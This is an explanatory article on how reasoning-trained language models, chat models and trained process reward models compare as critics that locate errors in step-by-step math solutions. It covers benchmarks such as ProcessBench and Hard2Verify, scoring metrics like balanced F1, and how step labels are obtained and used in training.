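# Reasoning-trained models as critics of other models' solutions

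## What a critic is asked to do, and how it is scored

In research on language models, a critic is a model that receives a problem and a worked solution and judges whether the solution is sound. If asked, it also identifies the first wrong step. The solution usually comes from another language model, called the generator. Most of this research uses mathematics, where solutions divide naturally into steps and a trained reader can usually tell which step fails. Developers use critics to pick the best of several attempts at a problem and to give feedback when training new generators.

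Checking only the final answer takes less work and is enough for many purposes, but it misses many errors in the reasoning. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), readers with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics examined model-written solutions whose final answers were correct. They found a faulty step in 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school problems and in 51.8% of the solutions to problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems. Proofs are harder still because they have no final answer to check, as Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) note in *LeanPRM*.

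### Kinds of critic and their verdicts

A chat model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, is a language model tuned to follow instructions. A reasoning-trained model has gone through further training, mostly by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for meeting a goal (here usually a correct final answer), and it writes long reasoning before it answers. Examples are OpenAI's o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, from Alibaba's Qwen team. The Qwen3 models can run with or without long reasoning, and they count as chat models when it is switched off.

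Either kind can act as a critic with just a prompt and no special training. By contrast, researchers train a step scorer, also called a process reward model (PRM), specifically to mark each step of a solution.

The verdict can take several forms. For ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which experts have marked the first error, Zheng and colleagues number the paragraphs of each solution from 0. They ask the model to "review and critique the solution paragraph by paragraph" and return the number of the paragraph with the earliest error, or −1 if it finds none (EvalScope's *ProcessBench* page reproduces the prompt). Only that number is scored, so a critic that explains the error well still gets no credit if the number is wrong.

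A critic can also be asked to label every step. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this for 200 solutions to recent olympiad-type problems, written by three leading models of 2025. From the labels it derives a verdict on the whole solution, which fails if any step is wrong, and the position of the first error. Asking for the first error directly gave different results. On a scale of 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5 at finding the first error when asked directly and 62.8 when the position was derived from its step labels, while the score of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Two critics' scores are therefore hard to compare unless the critics answered in the same format.

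Most step scorers write no critique. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes a scorer that runs once over the whole solution and gives, at the end of each step, the probability that the step is correct. Turning these probabilities into a verdict requires a threshold, and the first step that scores below it is the scorer's answer. For two scorers from the company Skywork, Zheng and colleagues picked the threshold that worked best on grade-school problems and used it for the harder ones too. Choosing the best threshold separately for each group of problems raised the scores by at most about four points. The distinction between critics and step scorers has since become less clear. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, for example, trained a model that writes out its reasoning before it labels the steps.

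### Where step scorers get their labels

Training a step scorer requires many solutions with a mark on each step, and the most direct way to get those marks is to ask people. Lightman and colleagues had human labellers mark each step of solutions to competition problems as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were technically valid but misleading or unpromising. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They trained the scorer only on marks up to the first incorrect step in each solution.

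Human marks are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with labels that require only the correct final answer to each problem. To label a step, it cuts the solution off after that step and has another model, the completer, finish the solution eight times. A "hard" label is 1 if any of the eight completions reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. A "soft" label is the fraction that reach it. If three of the eight completions reach the correct answer, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 3/8.

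Sampling completions from a step estimates the chance that it leads to the right answer, not whether the step itself is correct. The model completing the solution can recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a correct one. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained scorers on each kind of label. Those trained on human labels were much better at finding errors on ProcessBench, with less than a third as many training examples.

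### One case worked through

A problem in ProcessBench asks for the integer n, between 0 and 180, for which cos n° = cos 568°. The generator was Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small chat model. Its solution begins as follows, counting steps from 0:

- Step 0 recalls that the cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1 subtracts 360 from 568 and gets cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2 says that the cosine is symmetric about 180°, writes this as cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and so turns cos 208° into cos(−28°).
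- Step 3 uses the rule cos(−θ) = cos θ to get cos 28°, which points to n = 28.

Steps 0 and 1 are right. The identity in step 2 is false, because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. Without the minus sign, the solution equates cos 208°, which is about −0.88, with cos 28°, which is about +0.88. The cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(360° − θ). This gives cos 208° = cos 152°, so the right answer is n = 152. The experts' label for this solution is 2.

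Zheng and colleagues print the critique that QwQ-32B-Preview wrote for this case. The model accepts steps 0 and 1, then goes back and forth over the symmetries of the cosine before rejecting the identity by testing θ = 30°. The identity would make cos 30° equal to cos 150°, but the first is √3/2 and the second is −√3/2. The critique ends with the answer 2, without working out that n is 152.

Step 3 is hard to label. It correctly applies a valid rule to get cos(−28°) = cos 28°, but it carries forward an earlier mistake. Zheng and colleagues consider the correctness of such steps debatable, so they ask only for the earliest error. Pandit and colleagues follow the strict convention, familiar from mathematics competitions, that any step derived from a mistake is incorrect. In *BioPRM* (2026), which is about checking biological laboratory protocols, an early error does not automatically make later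 steps wrong. A critic that accepted step 3 could therefore gain credit under one convention and lose it under another.

Conventions also differ on what counts as an error. The ProcessBench annotators looked for faulty calculations, invalid deductions and misused concepts, and they counted a missing justification only if it affected the validity of the solution. Pandit and colleagues give no credit to a step that lacks sufficient support, even if it is true.

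### The first-error task and its scores

The cosine example uses the first-error task. Given a solution with steps s₀ to sₙ₋₁, the critic must return the index of the earliest flawed step, or −1 if every step is correct.

A critic is scored on two rates. The error-detection rate is the share of flawed solutions, or flawed steps, that it flags, and the acceptance rate is the share of sound ones that it passes. The first-error task is stricter than asking for a verdict of "sound" or "flawed", because a critic gets credit for a flawed solution only if it names the right step. In the cosine case, an answer of 1 or 3 earns no more credit than an answer of −1.

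Papers differ on which class they call positive. Pandit and colleagues and *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treat "correct" as the positive class, so their true positive rate (TPR) is the acceptance rate for correct solutions and their true negative rate (TNR) is the share of errors caught. Readers used to medical tests, where a positive result means the test has found the disease, will tend to read these rates backwards. A critic with a TPR near 100% may simply never object. *BioPRM* instead makes "error" the positive class in all its detection metrics.

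A critic can trade one rate for the other merely by being stricter or more lenient, so papers combine them. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the critic's accuracy on flawed cases (D) and its accuracy on sound cases (A):

balanced F1 = 2 × D × A / (D + A)

The name comes from Pandit and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues call the same quantity simply "F1", which invites confusion with the ordinary F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. (Precision would be the share of the critic's positive verdicts that are right.)

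The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs and is zero if either input is zero. A critic that accepts everything has 100% accuracy on sound cases and 0% on flawed cases, so its balanced F1 is 0. Its balanced accuracy, the plain average of the two rates, would still be 50%. It would also be right on 58% of the steps in Hard2Verify, where annotators labelled 1,080 of the 1,860 steps correct.

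The first three critics in the table are invented to show the arithmetic. The last two are chat models that Zheng and colleagues ran on the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench. All figures are percentages.

| Critic | Accuracy on flawed cases | Accuracy on sound cases | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything (invented) | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Lenient (invented) | 30 | 90 | 60 | 45 |
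| Even-handed (invented) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 0.9 | 98.3 | 49.6 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.0 | 0.8 | 16.4 | 1.6 |

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct accepts nearly every solution, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct objects to nearly every one, sound or not. Llama still locates the error in about a third of the flawed solutions, but errors in ProcessBench cluster in the early steps, so a critic that always objects to an early step will sometimes be right. Both models have a balanced F1 near zero.

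Leniency seems to be the more common of the two faults on difficult material. Pandit and colleagues found that as critics get weaker, their acceptance rate approaches 100% and their error-detection rate approaches zero. On the first-error task in Hard2Verify, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had a balanced accuracy of 49.4 and a balanced F1 of 2.5, which together imply that it located the error in little more than one flawed solution in a hundred.

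The same critic can get different results depending on how it is scored. The headline ProcessBench figure is the average of four balanced F1 scores, one for each group of problems, so the 400 grade-school solutions count as much as the 1,000 from Omni-MATH. Papers also differ on how to score a critic that gives no readable verdict, for instance because it reaches a length limit while still reasoning. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues count this as wrong, whereas Zhou and colleagues give it half credit, as if the critic had guessed at random. This choice probably affects reasoning-trained critics most, because they write the most.

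Zhou and colleagues label a solution correct if its final answer matches the reference, so their error-detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the critic catches. A solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning counts as correct.

### How Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench

Most comparisons of critics use ProcessBench, which contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four public test sets. It has 400 solutions to grade-school word problems from GSM8K, and 1,000 each to problems from MATH (competition problems), OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open chat models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions.

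Some generators broke their solutions into short fragments and others into long blocks. Zheng and colleagues therefore had one of the twelve generators, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, divide each solution again into paragraphs of one logical step each. They discarded any solution whose final answer changed in the process. For each test set, they then chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers.

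Annotators found errors in 259 of the 500 Omni-MATH solutions with correct answers, which left 759 flawed solutions and 241 sound ones instead of 500 of each. The GSM8K portion has 207 flawed solutions and 193 sound ones.

The annotators had to pass an examination first. Those who were unsure how to solve a problem still hesitated over its solutions, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions, which the critics do not get. Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three gave the same answer. If no three of the five agreed, Zheng and colleagues discarded the solution, and over the whole process they discarded about 30%. They also dropped the few solutions (under 1%) in which the final answer was wrong but the annotators had found no error.

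The first three experts were unanimous on 95.9% of the sound GSM8K solutions in the final set, but on only 47.8% of the flawed ones from Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be wrong, particularly on the olympiad-level problems, and that discarding solutions may have removed some of the hardest cases. A gap of a point or two between strong critics on the olympiad-level problems probably means little.

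The solutions in ProcessBench are also short, averaging five to nine steps depending on the group, and most of the errors come early. Reasoning-trained models can write many times that much before answering, with false starts and corrections unlike anything in ProcessBench.

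## Comparing reasoning models, chat models and step scorers

### ProcessBench, December 2024

Zheng and colleagues released ProcessBench in December 2024 and tested nineteen prompted critics and six step scorers on it. The only two reasoning-trained critics, o1-mini and QwQ-32B-Preview, scored highest, averaging 87.9 and 71.5. GPT-4o, the best chat model, averaged 61.9. The best step scorer, which Zheng and colleagues had trained on the human marks in PRM800K, averaged 56.5. All of these models are now old, so the pattern in the scores is more useful than the exact numbers.

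The table gives balanced F1 for each group of problems, with the grade-school problems on the left and the olympiad-level ones on the right.

| Critic | Kind | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | reasoning | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | reasoning | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | chat | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
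| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | chat | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | chat | 82.9 | 59.4 | 46.7 | 43.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | step scorer | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | step scorer | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | step scorer | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |

Every critic in the table does worse on Omni-MATH than on the grade-school problems in GSM8K, but o1-mini loses only 11 points while the others lose about 24 or more. Its lead over GPT-4o is therefore wider on the harder benchmarks, at 14 points on GSM8K, 25 on MATH, 36 on OlympiadBench and 29 on Omni-MATH. Its lead over the scorer trained on PRM800K grows from 25 points on GSM8K to 38 on Omni-MATH.

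QwQ-32B-Preview does not show the same pattern. It led GPT-4o by 9, 15, 6 and 8 points on the four groups, so its advantage was no larger on olympiad problems than on school problems. The comparison includes only two reasoning-trained critics, so the widening gap might be specific to o1-mini rather than a general effect of reasoning training.

The two accuracies behind each score show whether a critic is lenient or strict. On Omni-MATH, o1-mini located the error in 75% of the flawed solutions and passed 92% of the sound ones, compared with 45% and 66% for GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had nearly the same balanced F1 as GPT-4o but was more lenient, at 37% and 91%. QwQ-32B-Preview was too strict. On OlympiadBench it located the error in 61% of the flawed solutions, well ahead of any chat model, but passed only 55% of the sound ones, so using it as a filter would have discarded nearly half of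 the good solutions.

### Hard2Verify, October 2025

The solutions in ProcessBench came from open chat models of 2024. For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write stepwise proofs, without tools, for 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. After they discarded badly formatted solutions, 200 remained. Of these, 78.5% are for open-ended problems, which usually ask for a proof and have no short answer to match, compared with 10.3% in ProcessBench. Remembering the answer to a competition problem therefore helps a critic much less on Hard2Verify.

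The marking took 52 annotators more than 500 hours. Of these annotators, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. On average, a solution took 90 minutes to mark and another 63 minutes to review over three rounds. The annotators had the official solutions and could use mathematical software and language models. The use of language models is a possible weakness, since an annotator who relies on one may miss the same errors as the critics under test.

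If a step cites a theorem, the annotators also check that all of the theorem's assumptions hold. If a proof treats a second case as "similar" to the first, they check that the same argument works there. If a proof leaves out a case, no step contains the error, so they mark the last step wrong.

A step built on a mistake also counts as wrong, so one early mistake can make most of a solution's steps incorrect. A critic therefore has to find the mistake and trace which later steps depend on it.

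Pandit and colleagues score critics on three tasks: labelling every step, judging the whole solution and naming the first error. The step-level score pools all the steps in the benchmark. The whole-solution task is scored more leniently, because a critic that flags the wrong step of a flawed solution still gets the verdict right. The first-error scores below come from asking critics directly for the first wrong step, as in ProcessBench.

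The table shows balanced F1 on each task for twelve of the 29 models they tested. The last two columns give the step-level rates.

| Critic | Kind | Step-level | Whole solution | First error | Sound steps accepted (%) | Flawed steps caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | reasoning | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 | 94.4 | 78.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | reasoning | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 | 88.2 | 78.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | reasoning | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 | 94.5 | 61.7 |
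| o4-mini | reasoning | 68.1 | 81.7 | 57.6 | 97.5 | 52.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | reasoning | 62.3 | 72.8 | 45.4 | 90.3 | 47.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | reasoning | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 | 97.5 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | reasoning | 51.8 | 63.2 | 26.8 | 91.9 | 36.0 |
| Kimi K2 | chat | 42.8 | 51.7 | 31.4 | 96.0 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | chat | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 | 98.2 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | chat | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 | 98.4 | 10.1 |
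| UniversalPRM-7B | step scorer | 60.3 | 41.5 | 26.0 | 80.0 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | step scorer | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 | 89.5 | 22.1 |

On the first-error task, GPT-5 scored 69.7, against 21.3 for GPT-4.1 and 37.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. The rates for this task imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were correct and 158 were flawed. GPT-5 accepted 33 of the correct solutions and identified the first wrong step in 99 of the flawed ones. GPT-4.1 accepted 39 and identified the first wrong step in 19.

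With only 42 sound solutions, an acceptance rate near 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points either way, so gaps of a few points on the first-error or whole-solution task are weak evidence of a real difference.

ProcessBench scores did not predict Hard2Verify scores well. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a step scorer from Alibaba's Qwen team, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, higher than QwQ-32B-Preview and every other step scorer in the comparison, but less than half that on Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct fell from 58.0 to 2.5, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 61.2 to 16.4.

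Several things changed at once between the two benchmarks. The problems are harder, the marking is stricter, the generators are stronger, and the errors tend to come in the middle of a solution instead of near the start. There is separate evidence that the generator's strength matters. When Zhou and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B as a critic of mathematics solutions, it rejected 68% of the wrong ones written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Weak generators contradict themselves or make arithmetic errors, while strong ones tend to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

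Some reasoning-trained critics scored below step scorers on Hard2Verify. On the first-error task, Qwen3-32B (26.8) and Qwen3-8B (34.3) scored below the step scorer Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, even with long reasoning switched on. On the step-level task, UniversalPRM-7B, a 7-billion-parameter scorer, matched Claude Sonnet 4 and beat several larger reasoning-trained models.

The step scorers' results may not be directly comparable with those of the prompted critics. Pandit and colleagues chose each scorer's threshold by trying values from 0.1 to 0.9 on 100 of the 200 solutions. The rates they report for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B and UniversalPRM-7B fit 18 sound and 82 flawed solutions, which suggests that they cover only the other 100. If so, the scorers were tested on a smaller set than the prompted critics, and a single sound solution changes their acceptance rate for sound solutions by more than 5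 points. The scorers also had an advantage, because their thresholds were chosen using labelled solutions of the same kind as the test.

### How weak critics fail

The prompted critics all accepted between 84% and 98% of the correct steps, but their error-detection rates ranged from 10% to 79%. Nearly all of the difference in their balanced F1 scores comes from error detection.

GPT-5 flagged 614 of the 780 flawed steps, while GPT-4.1 flagged 110 and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct flagged 79. GPT-4.1 raised slightly fewer false alarms than GPT-5, passing 1,061 of the 1,080 sound steps compared with 1,019. A developer who used GPT-4.1 to clean a set of olympiad proofs would remove few sound steps but leave most of the flawed ones in place.

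A critic may have a low detection rate because it can't recognize errors or because it requires too much evidence before flagging them. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) calls a critic's general tendency to accept or reject its strictness, treats it as a separate source of mistakes, and examines it on ProcessBench and Hard2Verify. Balanced F1 doesn't show whether a lenient critic would do better if prompted to be harsher, so the score tables leave that question open for GPT-4.1. Pandit and colleagues lean towards lack of ability as the explanation for weak critics, because critics rank roughly in order of how well they solve hard problems themselves.

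Step scorers fail in a more mixed way. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B catches few flawed steps, like a weak chat model, yet it also rejects many sound solutions. It accepts 89.5% of sound steps, but a solution in Hard2Verify has about nine steps, and a single wrong objection fails the whole solution. If its false alarms were independent, a sound nine-step solution would pass with probability 0.895⁹, or about 37%. In fact, 56% of sound solutions passed, so the false alarms cluster in some solutions.

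Skywork-PRM-7B was an extreme case. It rejected 96% of the flawed solutions and passed only 18% of the sound ones.

### What the score tables cannot separate

The gaps between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 and between o1-mini and GPT-4o may not be due to reasoning training alone, because the models in each pair also differ in other ways. The tables allow only partial checks on these differences.

**Size.** Size made a large difference among chat models on ProcessBench. The Qwen2.5 chat models averaged 32.6 with 7 billion parameters, 52.2 with 14 billion, 49.3 with 32 billion and 61.2 with 72 billion. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of o1-mini or GPT-4o, so outsiders can't adjust for size when comparing them. Among open models, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 22 points higher than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has the same number of parameters and the same developer. Size mattered much less among the Qwen3 models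 on Hard2Verify, all of which had reasoning on. The versions with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters had step-level scores between 51.8 and 53.5.

Size also distorts the comparison with step scorers, most of which were small. Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter scorer that came within a few points of chat models ten times its size. They built it from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which averaged only 19.9 when prompted as a critic, so the scorer's improvement over that model comes from training on marked steps.

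Later models tend to be better at mathematics whatever their training, but two pairs of models on Hard2Verify suggest that release date does not fully explain the reasoning models' advantage. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o4-mini within days of each other in April 2025, and o4-mini, the reasoning model, scored 57.6 on the first-error task against 21.3 for GPT-4.1. Pandit and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, and a version of Kimi K2 from that September. DeepSeek-R1 scored 14 points higher on the first-error task and 19 points higher on the step-level task.

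**Number of samples.** In the main ProcessBench results, each open model attempted each case eight times, and its most common answer counted as the verdict. GPT-4o made one attempt with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token, and o1-mini made one sampled attempt. The headline comparison of QwQ-32B-Preview with GPT-4o is therefore between the most common of eight answers and a single answer.

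Zheng and colleagues also ran each open model once with greedy decoding, and the ranking changed. The table gives the average over the four groups of problems. The greedy averages are calculated from the published group scores.

| Critic | Eight votes | One greedy run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 71.5 | 49.1 | 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 58.5 | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 55.1 | 2.9 |
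| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 49.3 | 45.2 | 4.1 |

In a single greedy run, QwQ-32B-Preview was behind both of the large chat models and only 4 points ahead of the chat model of its own size. Both of its accuracies fell. On GSM8K it located 75% of errors, down from 82%, and passed 67% of sound solutions, down from 95%. A critic that had become stricter or more lenient would have improved on one rate and worsened on the other. Unstable verdicts, or long reasoning that never reached a readable answer, are likelier explanations. Greedy decoding may also work poorly for long reasoning. Pandit and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both used the developers' suggested sampling settings for the reasoning models they tested.

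This doesn't affect the result for o1-mini, which still led by 26 points with a single attempt, but it weakens the case that QwQ-32B-Preview was better than a chat model with the same compute.

A critic's overall score depends partly on which models wrote the solutions it judges. On Hard2Verify, three of the critics also wrote the solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85% of those in GPT-5's. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each caught a smaller share of the errors in Gemini's solutions than in the other two models'. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were fully correct, and all three critics found its errors the easiest to catch. A different set of solution writers could change the ranking of critics with similar scores.

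### The same weights with reasoning on and off

The cleanest test keeps a model's weights fixed and changes only whether it reasons at length before giving a verdict. Zheng and colleagues did not run this test, and Pandit and colleagues tested every Qwen3 model with long reasoning on. Zhou and colleagues come closest, with main experiments that use Qwen3 models with long reasoning off and an appendix that reruns Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with it on. They turn it off in the main experiments because, they argue, many uses of a critic need a quick verdict.

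Zhou and colleagues' test covers 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems in ordinary language. Fifteen models each attempted every problem 64 times, and their average success rate measures how easy the problem is. The critics then judged a sample of these solutions, labelling each only "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers sorted the problems into four equal groups by difficulty and compared the critics across them.

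Some patterns stayed the same with reasoning on. Critics passed a larger share of the correct solutions to easier problems and caught a smaller share of the wrong solutions from stronger generators.

With reasoning off, the share of wrong solutions that a critic caught showed no consistent relation to problem difficulty. With reasoning on, both Qwen3 models caught a larger share as the problems got easier, in all three subject areas. Zhou and colleagues conclude that long reasoning helps with error detection on easier problems but does not change the main dynamics.

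This does not fit well with the ProcessBench results, where o1-mini's lead over chat models was largest on olympiad problems. The two studies tested different critics and used different measures. ProcessBench measures whether a critic finds the exact step where the error occurs, while Zhou and colleagues measure only whether it rejects a wrong answer. Long reasoning may also help most on problems a model can handle, and o1-mini may have been able to handle more of the olympiad problems than Qwen3-8B. That would be consistent with QwQ-32B-Preview's lead not growing with difficulty, but two small studies with different designs cannot confirm it.

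The Qwen3 comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning, because the critics used greedy decoding with reasoning off and random sampling with it on. It covers two sizes of one model family, and Zhou and colleagues present the results as charts and trends, with no overall figure for how many points reasoning adds.

Pandit and colleagues provide related evidence from models with adjustable reasoning effort. The step-level scores of GPT-5 and both gpt-oss models rose when the effort went from low to high. This comparison again keeps the weights fixed, although a reasoning-trained model at low effort is still not a chat model.

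### Scores for models of 2026

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, tested several models released since Hard2Verify as single critics on all 200 of its solutions, with reasoning effort set to high. GPT-5.4 had a step-level balanced F1 of 83.9, about ten points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 73.7. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5 and GLM-5.2, the best open model they tested, 69.4. The margin of error is 2.8 points either way for GPT-5.4 and about 3 to 7 points for the other single models, so the order of the four models behind GPT-5.4 is uncertain.

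Opus 4.6 still errs on the lenient side. It caught 62.5% of the flawed steps, and 81.7% of the steps it flagged were flawed. These figures imply that it passed about 90% of the sound steps.

Wang and colleagues changed the prompt, so the drop from 83.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the 2025 table to 69.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in these results doesn't show that Google's critics got worse. They ask the critic for a list of defects instead of a yes or no on every step. Each defect needs an explanation, the steps concerned, a severity and a quotation as evidence, and they tell the critic to leave out vague complaints. They count a step as accepted if it appears in no defect of at least minor severity. A critic that reports the original mistake but not the later steps that inherit it would therefore lose points under the strict marking.

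They found that changing the prompt had little effect on GPT-5.4, which scored 85.3 with the original prompt and 83.9 with theirs. Other models may be more sensitive. With the original prompt, gpt-oss-120B had scored 74.6 in the 2025 tests, while the best of three separate runs by Wang and colleagues scored about 69. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores had already shifted by ten points when the answer format changed.

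GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 with the original prompt, almost the same as GPT-5's 85.8 a year earlier. Either the newer model is no better at this task or scores on the benchmark are near their limit. Some of the remaining disagreements between GPT-5.4 and the annotators may be due to labeling errors, which would prevent any critic from scoring much higher.

The number of attempts matters for these models too. Wang and colleagues had three copies of gpt-oss-120B judge each solution separately and then argue until they agreed. The result scored 82.3, about 13 points above the best single copy. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each Hard2Verify solution with the original prompt and counted a step as flawed if any run flagged it. The pooled runs caught around 90% of the flawed steps. Pooling this way lowers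 precision, because each extra run can add false alarms but never remove one. A score for "GPT-5.4 mini" or "gpt-oss-120B" therefore means little without the number of runs and the rule for combining them.

The evidence on newer models comes from whole proofs instead of marked steps. Barkallah and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 at high effort on 16 AI-written proofs of research-level problems. Mathematicians had refereed the proofs and found 24 distinct errors in 13 of them. In a single plain run, GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors, and 76% of its objections matched one that the referees had raised. The sample is very small, and GPT-5.5 partly graded itself, because it also merged the referees' reports into the list of errors and decided which objections matched.

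*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tests critics on proofs in advanced mathematics. GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" effort setting accepted 112 invalid proofs. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a smaller model, accepted 251 invalid proofs and rejected only 17 valid ones. These counts are for whole proofs and can't be converted into a step-level score, but the weaker critic again erred mostly by accepting invalid work.

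## Training a dedicated step scorer, with and without written reasoning

A developer who needs a critic can prompt a general reasoning model or train a step scorer. Prompting needs no labelled data, and the critic improves whenever a better model comes out. However, a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens per verdict and does not always do the job as asked. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prompted four open reasoning models to act as critics on the two olympiad-level groups of ProcessBench. Changing a few words in the instructions moved the score by up to 3 or 4 points. Many outputs contained no usable verdict because the model solved the problem itself instead of checking the solution, hit the token limit, or got stuck in a loop.

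Training a scorer takes labeled steps and compute, and the scorer may do worse on solutions unlike its training data. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored less than half as high on Hard2Verify as on ProcessBench, which suggests this can happen. A trained scorer does answer in a fixed format, though, and needs very little compute to run if it outputs only numbers.

### Scorers that output only numbers

The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into probabilities for the next token. To build a scorer, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team replaced that layer in Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct with two small layers that output a single number. The model takes the problem and the solution as input, and the number at the last token of each step is that step's score.

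With labels of 0 or 1, training reduces the cross-entropy between the label y and the score r:

loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

A correct step (y = 1) adds 0.11 to the loss if the scorer gives it 0.9, and 2.30 if the scorer gives it 0.1. For soft labels, they used the squared difference between the score and the label instead. They dropped every step after the first wrong one because labels on those steps might interfere with training.

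The recipe is simple, so most of the difference between scorers comes from the labels. Zhang and colleagues first labelled steps by sampling completions, as Math-Shepherd does. They generated six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 problems with known answers, and sampled eight completions from every step. They then trained 7-billion-parameter scorers on labels from different sources. The table gives balanced F1 on ProcessBench.

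| Source of step labels | Training examples | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Completions (the Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human marks (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The scorer trained on labels from the Qwen team's completions was the best on grade-school problems but poor on olympiad problems. One likely reason is that the completing model often fails on a hard problem even when it starts from a sound step, so many sound steps get a label of 0. The human marks covered only competition problems from MATH, yet the scorer trained on them did best on the harder groups.

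To avoid the cost of human marks, Zhang and colleagues combined the two automatic methods. Their consensus filtering keeps a solution only if the judge and the completions agree on where the first error is. Only about 40% of the 860,000 examples remained, but a scorer trained on those did about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. The two methods probably make different mistakes, so a label they agree on is more likely to be right.

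Hard and soft labels did about equally well on unfiltered data, but hard labels were clearly better after filtering. Zhang and colleagues also tried calling a step wrong unless at least two, three or more of the eight completions succeeded. Each stricter rule made the scorer worse, so they kept Math-Shepherd's hard labels.

The scorers trained this way, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and its 72B version, averaged 73.5 and 78.3 on ProcessBench. Both outscored Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge that helped label their data, which averages 61.2 when prompted as a critic. The gain was largest on solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Among the 259 Omni-MATH solutions of this kind, the 72B scorer located the error in 64.5% and the 7B scorer in 56.0%, compared with 28.2% for the scorer trained on human marks and at most 21% for the other open scorers.

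### DeepCritic: critiques first, then reinforcement learning

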